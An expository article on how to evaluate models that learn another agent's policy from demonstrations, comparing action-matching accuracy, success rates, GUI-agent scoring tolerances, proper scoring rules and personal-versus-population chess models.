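# Measuring how well a model has learned another agent's policy from observed behaviour

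## What is being judged, and the two basic measurements

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to behave from records of another agent's behaviour, rather than from hand-written rules or long trial and error. That agent can be a person steering a robot arm by remote control, a taxi driver, or another computer program. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the aim as approximating the rule by which the expert chooses its actions. Researchers in neighbouring fields use the same kind of record to forecast what the agent will do next or to explain what it was trying to achieve.

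How well a system seems to have learned an agent's policy depends heavily on the measure used. A system can reproduce nearly every recorded action and still fail at the task, or complete the task on every attempt while behaving quite unlike the agent in the recordings.

In a typical experiment, Cowling (2026), *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, used 225 recordings of a person guiding a cheap robot arm to pick up a green ball from among red ones and drop it in a basket. The person is the *demonstrator*, the agent (human or machine) whose behaviour the model observes. A model trained to predict or reproduce the demonstrator's actions is the *imitator*. Cowling trained on up to 200 of the recordings and kept the other 25 for scoring only. Scoring on these *held-out demonstrations* guards against rewarding a model that has merely memorised its training material.

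### The terms

A *state* is the agent's situation at one moment. For Cowling's arm, it consists of the images from two cameras and the positions of six joints. An *action* is what the agent does in that state, here a command to the joints. A *trajectory* is the ordered list of states and actions from one attempt, start to finish. Most researchers model the world as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

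A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a | s) for action a in state s. The definition uses probabilities because demonstrators do not always do the same thing in what looks like the same situation. Sometimes their behaviour really does vary. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes another possibility, in which an agent always takes its best action but looks random to an observer who sees only part of what the agent sees.

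The record does not contain the probabilities themselves. In Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's example of a car at a crossroads, the imitator learns that the driver turned right, but not that the driver had, say, an 80% chance of doing so. An evaluator therefore has to compare a whole policy with a sample of single choices.

A *reward* is a number that measures how good a state or action is for the agent. An agent that plans ahead tries to maximize its total reward over time. In chess, the reward is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw. Cleaning a table has no obvious reward formula, which is one reason to learn from demonstrations.

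Two families of methods use such records. *Behavioural cloning* treats the problem as ordinary supervised learning. The engineer collects demonstrations, picks a type of model (often a neural network), chooses a penalty for each gap between the model's action and the demonstrator's, and adjusts the model until the total penalty is small. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the reward function that would explain the behaviour. Standard methods can then derive a policy from that function. Rawat and Rust trace the idea to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who in 2000 gave two motives for it: to model how humans and animals learn, and to supply the reward for building a capable agent.

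The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts policy cloning with inverse reinforcement learning, using example routes from an expert driving across a city. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, but it has no example to follow at a junction the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might instead infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which also applies to streets outside the examples.

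### Three purposes

*Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (Li, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) gives the objective of the field as π<sub>θ</sub> ≈ π<sub>E</sub>, meaning that the trained policy should approximate the expert's. How close the approximation must be, and in which states, depends on what the model is for.

A model's purpose may be to predict what the agent will do. Rawat and Rust cite a study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh in which a model correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a sample kept out of training. Such a model should be judged by how well its predictions match what the drivers did, including their detours and mistakes. A model that found better routes than the drivers would be a worse predictor. The study used inverse reinforcement learning, but its model was still judged on prediction, so the training method does not determine which measurement is appropriate.

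If the model is instead meant to act in the agent's place, the outcome matters more than the detours. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that the exact trajectory matters in some tasks, while in others a different path to the same result is entirely valid. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot benchmark that varies how much of the demonstrated behaviour the robot can reuse. The robot receives a video of a person making tea with a tea bag and then has to act in its own scene. If the same objects are in the same places, it can copy the motion. If the tea bag has moved, it needs a new motion to reach the same end. If there are loose leaves instead of a bag, only the task "make tea" carries over. If there is only matcha powder, the robot has to serve the same intent by mixing instead of steeping. Performance across nine models held steady until that last kind of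 substitution and then collapsed, which an evaluator testing only the matching scenes would have missed.

The remaining purpose is to explain what the agent wants. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) separates this from prediction, using "policy reconstruction" for rebuilding an agent's decision-making from its observed actions and "plan recognition" for identifying its goals and plans. Explanations are useful when conditions change. Denmark has long taxed new cars at some of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that nobody can predict the effect of a cut from past purchases alone. Economists whose work Rawat and Rust describe therefore estimated the preferences behind the purchases and computed what buyers with those preferences would do under other tax rates. Agreement with recorded behaviour is weak evidence for such an explanation,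 because many different reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well.

### Two measurements, on two sets of states

*Action-matching accuracy* is the share of recorded states in which the model's action equals the demonstrator's. With N recorded states s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>N</sub>, the demonstrator's actions a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>N</sub>, and the model's choice â(s) in state s (its most probable action, if it gives probabilities):

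$$\text{action-matching accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat a(s_i)=a_i\right]$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the two actions agree and 0 when they differ. Continuous actions, such as joint angles and steering commands, almost never agree exactly, so evaluators use the *action error*, the average distance between predicted and recorded actions. For models that output probabilities, evaluators can also use log loss, which depends on the probability the model gave to the recorded action.

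*Success rate* is the share of attempts in which the imitator completes the task. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, define it over a set of M trajectories τ<sub>1</sub>, …, τ<sub>M</sub>, one per attempt:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} G(\tau_j)$$

Here G(τ) is 1 if the trajectory contains the goal state and 0 otherwise. Zhou and colleagues instead count a simulated run as a success only if every goal condition holds when the run ends. A robot that sets a cup on a shelf and then knocks it off succeeds under Gavenski and colleagues' definition but fails under Zhou and colleagues' definition.

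Both formulas average ones and zeros, but the states come from different sources. Action-matching accuracy uses states that the demonstrator reached, so a wrong action by the imitator has no effect on the next state it is tested on. A score computed on recorded behaviour, without letting the imitator act, is an *offline score*. Success rate requires *live runs*, which are trials in the real world or a simulator where the imitator's own actions determine what it faces next. A policy's *state distribution* is how often it reaches each state when it acts. The imitator's state distribution can differ from the demonstrator's even when their actions mostly agree.

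### A grid with a pit

The two measurements can disagree completely, as a small invented example shows. An agent moves on a grid, labelled by column and row, from (0,0) in the bottom left corner to a goal at (5,5). Square (3,1) is a pit that ends the run. The demonstrator goes five steps right along the bottom row and then five steps up, which gives ten recorded states with one action each.

Imitator A does the same, except that it steps up at (3,0). Imitator B follows a simpler rule, going up to the top row and then right.

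| | Action-matching accuracy | Success from (0,0) | Success averaged over the ten recorded squares as starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator A | 90% | 0% | 60% |
| Imitator B | 50% | 100% | 90% |

A agrees with the demonstrator at nine of the ten recorded states. In a live run, it takes three correct steps, reaches (3,0), and falls into the pit, so it never reaches the other six states where it agrees. B disagrees at all five states where the demonstrator moved right, yet it climbs the left edge, crosses the top row, and reaches the goal in ten steps, the same number as the demonstrator.

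B's rule also gives "up" at (3,0), the square that makes A fail. B has the same fatal error as A, plus four harmless disagreements, and succeeds only because its route never passes through (3,0). The last column of the table reveals the error by starting one run from each recorded square. B fails once, from (3,0), and A fails from that square and the three before it. A success rate therefore depends on both the policy and the starting points, and a policy with a perfect score from one start can still have a serious fault elsewhere.

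Which imitator has learned better depends on its intended use. A is much better at predicting the demonstrator, while B is the better stand-in for getting from (0,0) to the goal. Neither percentage helps much in explaining what the demonstrator wants. The recorded route fits an agent that wants to reach the goal by any shortest path, but it fits equally well an agent that likes to stay on the bottom row for as long as it can. B has learned the task if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

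A's single error is immediately fatal because of the pit. Without the pit, A would land on (3,1), a square absent from the recording, and could make further errors from there. An imitator can also fail when every action it takes appears in the demonstrations. Gavenski and colleagues construct a grid with eleven recorded trajectories that take different routes, and an imitator that picks the most common recorded action in each square. No other rule that assigns one action to each square could match more of the recorded actions. But in one square the most common action is "left" (four times out of ten) and in its neighbour it is "right" (six out of ten), so the imitator moves back and forth between the two forever. Each action belongs to a sensible route, but the imitator keeps switching routes before it finishes one. It never reaches the goal from half of the other squares on the grid.

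Measures of distance between whole trajectories have the same problem. As Gavenski and colleagues point out, they can favour an agent that follows the teacher closely but stops just before the goal over one that reaches the goal by a very different path.

### The order of the evaluator's work

The evaluator should state the purpose, including what counts as success and where the runs begin, before measuring anything. In the grid example, choosing the purpose afterwards could favour either imitator.

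The next step is to score the model's actions on held-out demonstrations, mainly because this takes little extra effort, as the code that trains the model can usually compute the score. A model that does badly even on the demonstrator's own states may have failed to learn at all. It may also have learned another route, as B did, so there is reason to look at where the disagreements occur before discarding it. If the goal is only to predict actions in situations like those in the record, this score may be most of the evaluation needed.

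A model that will act has to be tested by running it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, says that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy's own actions affect what it encounters, and that evaluators need full-task trials as well. On a real robot, each run takes minutes of attention and a reset by hand, as Cowling notes, which makes it tempting to rely on the offline score alone.

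An evaluator who has both numbers for several trained models can check whether the models with better offline scores also succeed more often. Cowling did this for 82 saved models and 930 live runs. In the most common failure, the arm never left its resting position. Held-out demonstrations could not have exposed this failure, because the demonstrator always moved.

If the model also infers a goal or a reward function, that inference needs a separate test, preferably under conditions that differ from those of the demonstrations. Rawat and Rust show that two reward functions can produce identical behaviour in the original setting but different behaviour once the consequences of actions change. More data from the original setting will not distinguish between them.

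## Scoring predicted actions against recorded actions

Measuring action-matching accuracy requires a rule for deciding when two actions are the same. On a grid the rule is obvious, because two actions match only if they are the same move, such as "up". But two people pressing the same button on a phone will touch it at slightly different points, so the evaluator has to decide how much difference to allow. The evaluator also has to decide how to average over steps and what to compare the result with. These decisions can change a score by more than the difference between competing models.

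### What counts as a match

The strictest rule counts a prediction as correct only if it equals the recorded action. The software library d3rlpy, which is used for learning from recorded behaviour, applies this rule to the model's top-ranked action. Its documentation says that a large percentage of matches is better if the recorded behaviour is near-optimal. That condition matters if the model is meant to perform the task, but not if it is meant to predict the demonstrator.

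Exact equality is too strict for taps on a screen, so researchers who train models to operate phones and computers allow a tolerance. In *Android in the Wild* (2023), a dataset of 715,000 recordings of people using Android devices, two taps match if they are no more than 14% of the screen apart, or if both fall inside the same button or text field after the evaluator enlarges its outline to 240% of its original size. Two scrolls match if both are vertical or both are horizontal, so scrolling up can match scrolling down.

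Later work often kept the 14% tolerance, but neighbouring switches in a settings menu can be closer together than that, so pressing the wrong one can be scored as correct. *See, Think, Act* (2025), which trains models to operate such switches, therefore reduces the tolerance to 4% of the screen when no outline of the switch is available, and keeps 14% for more general tasks.

Another method checks whether the predicted tap lands on the right object. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024), which introduced the widely used AndroidControl dataset, counts a tap as correct anywhere inside the bounding box of the recorded target, since a real phone would respond in the same way. It also treats some different actions as equivalent, such as the system's "back" command and a tap on the on-screen Back button. Some papers report results under both distance and bounding-box rules.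 *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) gives one score for choosing the right type of action, another for clicking within 14% of the screen width of the recorded point, and a third that requires the click to fall inside the target's box. A click just outside the box can therefore count as correct on the second score but not the third. The paper calls the third score a "success rate", although it is computed offline, without the model acting.

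Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, measured how much the scoring rule affects results. They scored five models on the harder AndroidControl tasks, first by how far the predicted point was from the recorded point, and then by whether it fell inside the target's bounding box. Finally, they corrected tasks whose instructions or recorded answers they judged faulty.

| Model | Point matching | Bounding box | Bounding box, corrected tasks |
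|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-3B | 41.5% | 49.4% | 54.4% |
| GUI-R1-7B | 46.3% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| Infi-GUI-R1 | 59.0% | 67.6% | 70.7% |
| Magma-R1 | 57.6% | 69.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.2% | 71.7% | 76.5% |

The change from points to boxes raised every score by 7 to 11.5 percentage points and reversed the order of Infi-GUI-R1 and Leung and colleagues' own model, Magma-R1. Qwen3-VL-235B's gain probably has another cause as well, because its score for choosing the right type of action also rose, from 67% to 83%, and a rule about where clicks land should not affect that. This score changed by about two percentage points or less for the other four models, so their gains give a cleaner estimate of the effect of using boxes.

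Some of the corrected tasks had more than one sensible next action. In one, the user wants a recipe for venison goulash. The recorded action is typing the text. Tapping the search bar first is just as reasonable, but the original benchmark marked it wrong. The corrections added another 3 to 6 points. Leung and colleagues looked for faults only in tasks that all of their reference models had failed, so a correction could only raise those models' scores, and faulty labels that any of them happened to match stayed in the data.

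*OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentNetBench, a benchmark of 100 desktop tasks with several acceptable actions written by hand for each step. Clicks have to land in a box. For typed text, the score depends on the edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Keyboard shortcuts have to match exactly, and the model has to declare the task finished at the right step.

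Accepting alternatives to the recorded action makes sense if the model is meant to do the task, but it is a mistake if the model is meant to predict a particular person, because that person's habit of using one Back button rather than the other is part of what the model should have learned.

### Continuous actions

Continuous actions are scored by action error instead of matching, and the choice of distance measure matters when the demonstrator does different things in the same situation. For example, a driver might pass an obstacle in the road on the left in 70% of the recordings and on the right in the other 30%, with steering left coded as −1 and steering right as +1.

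A model that has to output one number can minimise its average squared error by predicting the mean of the recorded actions. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) uses this property in predicting how people value lotteries. Here the mean is −0.4, a partial left turn that the driver never made and that may hit the obstacle. Its average squared error is 0.84, against 1.20 for a model that always steers fully left, as the driver did most of the time. Average absolute error reverses the order, with 0.84 for the partial turn and 0.60 for the full one. Neither measure gives a model any credit for knowing that the driver sometimes goes right.

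*Diffusion-2BC* (2026), on learning to drive from recordings, distinguishes two versions of this problem. If the recordings include commands such as "turn left", the model can take the command as an input, which removes the ambiguity. If several valid actions occur without labels, the model has to learn their distribution.

An evaluator can score such a distribution with the *continuous ranked probability score*, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe as the most popular score for real-valued quantities in meteorology. For a predicted distribution P and a recorded action y, it is

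$$\text{CRPS}(P,y)=\mathbb{E}\,|X-y|-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X-X'|$$

where X and X′ are independent draws from P. Lower is better. The first term is the average distance from the recorded action, and the second removes the penalty for spreading the prediction out. If the model predicts a single value, the second term is zero and the score is the ordinary absolute error. A model that gives the driver's true 70/30 split scores 0.42 on average, better than either single-valued prediction.

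When an action has several components, such as a robot's joint angles and the opening of its gripper, the average distance between predicted and recorded actions depends on the units used for each component. Evaluators can divide each component by its typical variation to keep any one component from dominating the score.

### Averaging over steps

Pooling all recorded steps gives long tasks more weight than short ones. *Android in the Wild* scores each recording separately, with a partial score, the number of correct steps divided by the recording's length, and a complete score that requires every step to match. *BacktrackAgent* (2025) shows how accuracy on steps can differ from accuracy on whole tasks, using three tasks of three, three and four steps. The model gets the location right on seven of the ten steps and the text right on six. Only one task has every location right, and none has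 all the text right. The complete score is still an offline score, since the model sees the demonstrator's screens throughout.

A pooled average also hides differences between types of action. In *T2T Technical Report* (2026), training a model on action sequences extracted from video tutorials raised its overall score on AgentNetBench only from 63.56% to 65.23%. But its score on double clicks rose from 11.76% to 70.59%, and its score on ending the task rose from zero to 21.65%. Its score on ordinary clicks fell from 74.99% to 73.44%. Ordinary clicks make up about two thirds of the recorded actions and double clicks about 1.5%, so the small loss on ordinary clicks outweighs the large gain on double clicks.

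An overall average may hide poor performance on an important action type. *OPENCUA* reports that OpenCUA-32B scored higher overall than OpenAI's computer-use agent, 79.1% against 73.1%, but was much worse at recognising that a task was finished, 55.7% against 80.0%. Reporting each type separately avoids this problem. Averaging the types with equal weight does too, but rare types then make the result noisy. AgentNetBench, for example, has fewer than twenty double clicks. Some evaluators also score only the critical parts of a demonstration.

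### Floors and ceilings for accuracy

In the full set of recordings behind AgentNetBench, roughly 60% of the actions are clicks. A program that ignores the screen and always answers "click" scores about 60% on action type. An accuracy of 65% would be only a small improvement on that, but it would be a large one if there were ten equally common action types, because always giving the same answer would then score 10%.

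*Chance-corrected agreement* adjusts for this. The most common version, Cohen's kappa, is

$$\text{kappa}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-c}{1-c},\qquad c=\sum_k m_k d_k$$

Here m<sub>k</sub> is the share of steps on which the model chooses action k, d<sub>k</sub> is the demonstrator's share, and c is the accuracy expected if someone shuffled the model's choices at random among the steps. For the "always click" program, accuracy and c are both 60%, so kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

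A model can have a positive kappa and still be less accurate than the best constant guess. Suppose the demonstrator clicks on 60% of steps, types on 20% and scrolls on 20%, and the model predicts the three actions in the same proportions. Then c, the agreement expected by chance, is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 44%. If the model's accuracy is 55%, its kappa is about 0.2, but always guessing "click" would be right 60% of the time. The accuracy of the best constant guess is therefore worth reporting alongside kappa.

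Kappa also treats 100% as the best possible accuracy, which is wrong when the demonstrator doesn't always act the same way in the same situation. If "left" and "right" are treated as two discrete actions in the obstacle example, a perfect model of the driver assigns them probabilities of 70% and 30%. Scored on its most probable action, this model always predicts "left" and is correct 70% of the time. A model that has only learned to predict "left" also scores 70%.

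If the perfect model instead picks its actions at random from the right probabilities, as the driver seems to, its accuracy falls to 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, even though its behaviour is now more like the driver's. An evaluator comparing two models' accuracies therefore needs to know whether each model gave its top choice or sampled.

The accuracy ceiling also depends on the model's inputs. Suppose half of the obstacles stand near the right-hand kerb, and the driver always passes these on the left but passes the others on the left only 40% of the time. The driver still goes left 70% of the time overall, but a model that receives each obstacle's position can reach 80% accuracy by predicting "left" for the obstacles near the kerb and "right" for the rest.

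Fudenberg and colleagues put the floor and the ceiling into one measure, which they call *completeness*:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{error}_{\text{naive}}-\text{error}_{\text{model}}}{\text{error}_{\text{naive}}-\text{error}_{\text{best}}}$$

The naive error is the error of a simple rule such as guessing at random. A lookup table provides an estimate of the best achievable error. It records what people most often did in each situation and predicts the same action for new cases.

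They applied the measure to records of people playing simple games for the first time, with three possible choices in each. Their model assumes that players think a limited number of steps ahead about one another. Its error was 49% on one group of games and 44% on another, but its completeness was almost equal, at 68% and 67%, because the lookup table's error was also lower on the second group, at 34% compared with 41% on the first. On a third group, where one choice stood out more clearly, the model's error was 28% and its completeness 97%.

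Low completeness suggests that a better model could predict more accurately from the same information. Liang (2025) points out in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that when completeness is already high, further improvement requires new inputs, such as the position of the obstacle.

The lookup table works only if the record contains many observations of each situation. That is possible in a laboratory where everyone plays the same games, but a robot's camera almost never records the same image twice. The usual substitute, Liang writes, is to train a flexible machine-learning model and treat its error as the lowest achievable. This can make the model being scored look more complete than it is, because the flexible model may have missed something too. When the demonstrators are people, their consistency with themselves can serve as a ceiling. In *PRISM-X*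 (2026), for example, people's ratings of four AI models and their explicit rankings put the same model first 68.8% of the time.

### Scoring the probabilities

*Top-k accuracy* is the share of recorded states in which the demonstrator's action is among the model's k most probable actions. It gives credit for plausible alternatives and suits a system that offers a person a short list of suggestions. Some papers use the name differently; in *PRISM-X*, for example, a top-3 match requires the first three places to be in the right order. Top-k accuracy still does not measure the probability the model assigned to each action, and for the driver with two options, top-2 accuracy is always 100%.

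*Log loss* uses the probability itself. If the model gives probability π̂(a<sub>i</sub> | s<sub>i</sub>) to the recorded action in state s<sub>i</sub>, then over N steps

$$\text{log loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln \hat\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

Log loss is measured in *nats* when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A model that gave probability 1 to every recorded action would have a log loss of zero. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the model gives a recorded action a probability of 1%, the loss for that action is 4.6 nats, and if it gives a probability of zero, the loss is infinite.

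The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and what happened, counting the recorded action as 1 and every other action as 0. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which uses it to judge AI forecasts of real events, averages the squared differences over the possible outcomes as well as over the predictions. With two actions, this keeps the score between 0 and 1, which limits how much one very bad prediction can affect the average. Some authors sum over the outcomes instead, which doubles the score when there are two actions.

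These are the expected scores for four models of the driver who passes on the left 70% of the time:

| Model's probability of "left" | Accuracy, top choice | Accuracy, sampled choice | Log loss (nats) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (perfect) | 70% | 58% | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 70% | 69.6% | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | infinite | 0.30 |
| 45% | 30% | 48% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

Top-choice accuracy gives the first three models the same score. It also ranks the 99% model far above the 45% model, although 45% is closer to the true probability. Log loss and the Brier score rank the perfect model first and the 45% model second.

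Both are *strictly proper scoring rules*, meaning that the expected score is best only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. They can still rank imperfect models differently. A model that gives "left" a probability of 40% has a log loss of 0.79 and a Brier score of 0.30, so it does better than the 99% model on log loss and slightly worse on the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such differences persist even with unlimited data, so the evaluator has to choose a score suited to the application. Log loss is the better choice if treating a real possibility as almost impossible would be a serious error.

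Even the perfect model has a log loss of 0.61 nats. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) divides the expected loss into a part that remains when the predicted probabilities are exactly right and an excess caused by errors in them. For log loss, the first part is the *entropy* of the demonstrator's behaviour, which measures how unpredictable it is. The excess is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the true distribution to the model's (*Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, 2026). The 99% model's excess is 1.39 − 0.61 = 0.78 nats.

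The evaluator usually does not know the entropy of the agent's policy, so a single log loss is hard to interpret. The difference between two models' log losses on the same recordings is easier to interpret because the entropy cancels.

To avoid infinite scores, programmers sometimes set a floor under the probability before taking the logarithm. *AlphaBet* (2026), on training language models to forecast events, shows that the floored score is no longer proper. Suppose a demonstrator takes some action once in 2,000 steps and the floor is one in 1,000. When the action occurs, a model that gave it zero probability gets the same penalty as the perfect model, and it scores slightly better on all the other steps. Its advantage is only about 0.0005 nats per step, but the score still favours a model that rules out something the demonstrator does. Mixing a little probability for every action into the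 model's predictions before scoring also avoids infinite scores, and the result is an ordinary log loss for a slightly altered model.

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the demonstrator takes the predicted actions. For example, when it gives an action a probability of 70%, the demonstrator should take that action about 70% of the time. To check this, evaluators typically group predictions of similar probability and compare each group's average probability with the observed frequency. Calibration matters when the probabilities will guide decisions, such as how much room a planner should leave another car.

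Calibration is easy to achieve without learning much. For the obstacles described above, a model that predicts "70% left" regardless of their position is perfectly calibrated. So is one that predicts "100% left" for those near the right-hand kerb and "40% left" for the others. The first has a log loss of 0.61 nats and the second 0.34. The second is *sharper*, meaning that its predictions are less uncertain on average. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains that proper scores reward calibration and sharpness together, so a model cannot get a good score merely by predicting the average every time.

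### When the record holds one action per state

Most recordings show only one choice by the demonstrator in each situation. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* that accuracy against such single choices is a poor measure of whether a model behaves like a person. They discuss language models that stand in for people in surveys and social experiments, but the argument applies to any demonstrator whose choices vary in the same situation.

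They measure a model's true error in a state by its *total variation distance* from the demonstrator, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Then they compare two models on a single recorded action, going through every possible outcome:

- **Both models have the same top action.** They receive the same accuracy. Yet one may be perfect while the other puts all its probability on that action. If the demonstrator takes it with probability p<sub>max</sub>, the second model's true error is 1 − p<sub>max</sub>.
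- **Their top actions differ, and neither is the recorded one.** Both score zero, even if one of them is perfect and the demonstrator simply did something less usual that day.
- **Their top actions differ, and one is the recorded one.** Accuracy prefers the model that matched. If the driver happened to pass on the right, a model that is certain of "right" beats the perfect model, which answered "left".

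The reversal in the last case is due to chance, and more data corrects it. A model's expected accuracy is the probability that the demonstrator takes the action the model rates most likely, and no model has a higher expected accuracy than the perfect one. Over 25 recorded passes, the model that is certain of "right" would beat the perfect model less than 2% of the time. However, more data doesn't break the tie in the first case or correct the misranking of imperfect models, like the 99% and 45% models in the table.

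To say when this matters, Wang, Chen and Wen define a *subjectivity coefficient* from the entropy of the demonstrator's choice. In its normalised form, for K possible actions with probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>K</sub>,

$$s=\frac{-\sum_{k}p_k\ln p_k}{\ln K}$$

It is 0 if the demonstrator always does the same thing and 1 if all actions are equally likely. The driver's 70/30 split already gives 0.88. For three or more actions, they show that any model which puts all its probability on one action has a true error of at least

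$$1-p_{\max}\;\ge\;\frac{s\ln K-\ln 2}{\ln(K-1)}$$

The second inequality follows from Fano's inequality, which links entropy to the error of the best single guess. With four actions of probability 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, s is 0.68 and the bound is 0.23, while the actual minimum error is 0.30. With four equally likely actions, the bound is 0.63 and the actual minimum is 0.75. When s ln K is below ln 2, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. For four actions, this happens when s is below 0.5.

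The bound applies only to models that are certain of one action. Wang, Chen and Wen argue that ordinary training on single choices pushes a model towards such certainty, because log loss on the training examples is lowest when the model gives each recorded answer probability 1. Their proof assumes that the model can fit every example separately, which amounts to memorising the data. Such memorising would lead to a poor log loss on held-out demonstrations.

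A single action per state is enough for log loss to identify the right model on average. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general result that, if each situation comes with one outcome drawn from its true distribution, the expected value of a strictly proper score is lowest when the model has the true distribution in essentially every situation. The perfect model of the driver has a higher loss than the 99% model each time the driver goes left, and a much lower loss each time the driver goes right. Over enough recordings, its average loss is lower, even though no one has ever observed the same pass twice.

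Wang, Chen and Wen also built a benchmark, SubjSim, that records the whole distribution for comparison. They asked 193 people 100 survey questions and had them spread a set of balls over the possible answers to show how likely they were to give each one. They trained the models only on the answer with the most balls, then tested them on the same questions with people who were not in the training data.

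Ordinary training on single answers left a KL divergence of 1.29 from the people's stated distributions. The paper's own method, SALT, replaces each single answer with the mix of answers that similar people gave to the same question, and draws on a wider group of people when the answers seem more varied. SALT reduced the KL divergence to 0.29. The total variation distance fell less, from 0.40 to 0.27. On the most subjective third of the questions, SALT reduced the KL divergence by 97%.

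These results are about training methods, so they do not directly test the claim that accuracy misranks models. The argument also treats a recorded answer as a random draw, whereas in SubjSim it is always the person's favourite. A model trained on favourites would be too confident about each person even with unlimited data, which may exaggerate the benefit of blending in other people's answers. The balls record how people say they would answer, which may differ from how they would answer if asked repeatedly.

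On the least subjective questions, SALT did better on KL divergence but worse on total variation distance, since blending in other people's answers can only make a clear choice less clear. When the demonstrator nearly always does the same thing in a given state, one recorded action is an adequate label and accuracy is an adequate score. Accuracy is also adequate if the user needs only the most likely action. If the user needs the probabilities, log loss on single actions can still rank models over a large set of held-out demonstrations, but it cannot show how the demonstrator's behaviour varies in one particular state. Measuring that variation requires repeated observations of the state, or pooling across similar states on the assumption that the demonstrator treats them alike.

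## Testing whether the model has learned this particular agent

Most chess players recapture when they lose a piece, and most drivers stop at a red light. A model that has learned only such common habits can predict a particular player or driver fairly well, so high accuracy and low log loss are weak evidence that a model has learned one agent's policy. An evaluator gets better evidence by comparing the model with a model of agents in general, to test whether observations of this agent improve the predictions and whether the improvement holds in situations that the observations did not cover.

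### The gain over a population model

The comparison needs two models. A *population model* learns from the records of many agents. A *personal model* also uses records of the particular agent, either as training data or as input. The evaluator scores both models on the same held-out demonstrations from that agent.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent is a club chess player. The population model predicts 52% of her moves and the personal model 55%. To find out how predictable she is, the evaluator shows her some of the same positions again a few weeks later, and she repeats her earlier move 60% of the time. If no model could do better than 60%, the personal model has closed

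$$\frac{55-52}{60-52}=37.5\%$$

of the available gap. This is Fudenberg and colleagues' completeness, with the population model as the naive rule.

Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the agent's own consistency instead. The personal model then scores 55/60, or 92%, which looks close to perfect, but the population model scores 87% with no information specific to her.

Her consistency can underestimate the ceiling. It is the chance that two of her own choices agree, and a model that always predicts her favourite move can beat it. If she chose between two moves with the same probabilities in every position, a consistency of 60% would mean that she plays her favourite about 72% of the time. The ceiling would then be 72%, and the personal model would have closed only about 15% of the gap. However, if she remembers the positions, she may repeat herself more often than she otherwise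 would, which makes the ceiling look too high.

A gain of three points can also be luck. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 moves, and that only the personal model is right on 90 of them and only the population model on 60. McNemar's test uses just these 150 moves. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of between 1% and 2%. With 200 moves and the same proportions, the split is 18 to 12 and the probability is above 25%. McNemar's test also treats moves as independent, but moves from the same game tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

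The average can also hide where the gain comes from. Club players tend to repeat the same openings. If openings make up a quarter of the moves, a personal model that is 12 points better in the opening and no better afterwards also gains three points overall. It has memorised her openings and does not predict her moves any better in unfamiliar positions. Holding out whole games does not solve this, because she plays the same openings in those games too, so the evaluator has to score unfamiliar positions separately.

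### Chess players at different levels

Chess provides unusually good data for this test because people play millions of games online and every player has a rating. The main studies model players of a given strength rather than individuals, but the same test applies. A model of weak players should predict weak players' moves better than a model of strong players does.

Programs built to win do not pass this test. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, made nine test sets from chess games on Lichess, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. They left out each player's first five moves, which are often memorised, and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. That left about 500,000 positions per band.

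The chess engine Stockfish chose the human's move in 33% to 41% of positions. Limiting how many moves ahead it searches, the usual way to weaken such an engine, did not make it play more like a weak human. Every version tested matched strong players more often than weak ones, and the strongest versions were the best predictors of players at almost all levels. Leela, an engine that learns by playing against itself, matched up to 46% of the human moves, but its versions were no more specific to a particular skill level. One version matched 40% of moves at each of the ratings 1100, 1500 and 1900.

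McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained Maia, a network of Leela's type, to predict human moves. They made nine versions, each trained on 12 million games from one rating band. Accuracy ranged from 46% to almost 53%, and was lowest when the version for 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. Each version was most accurate on players near the level it had trained on, and less accurate on players further above or below it. This pattern is the evidence that Maia had learned something specific to each level.

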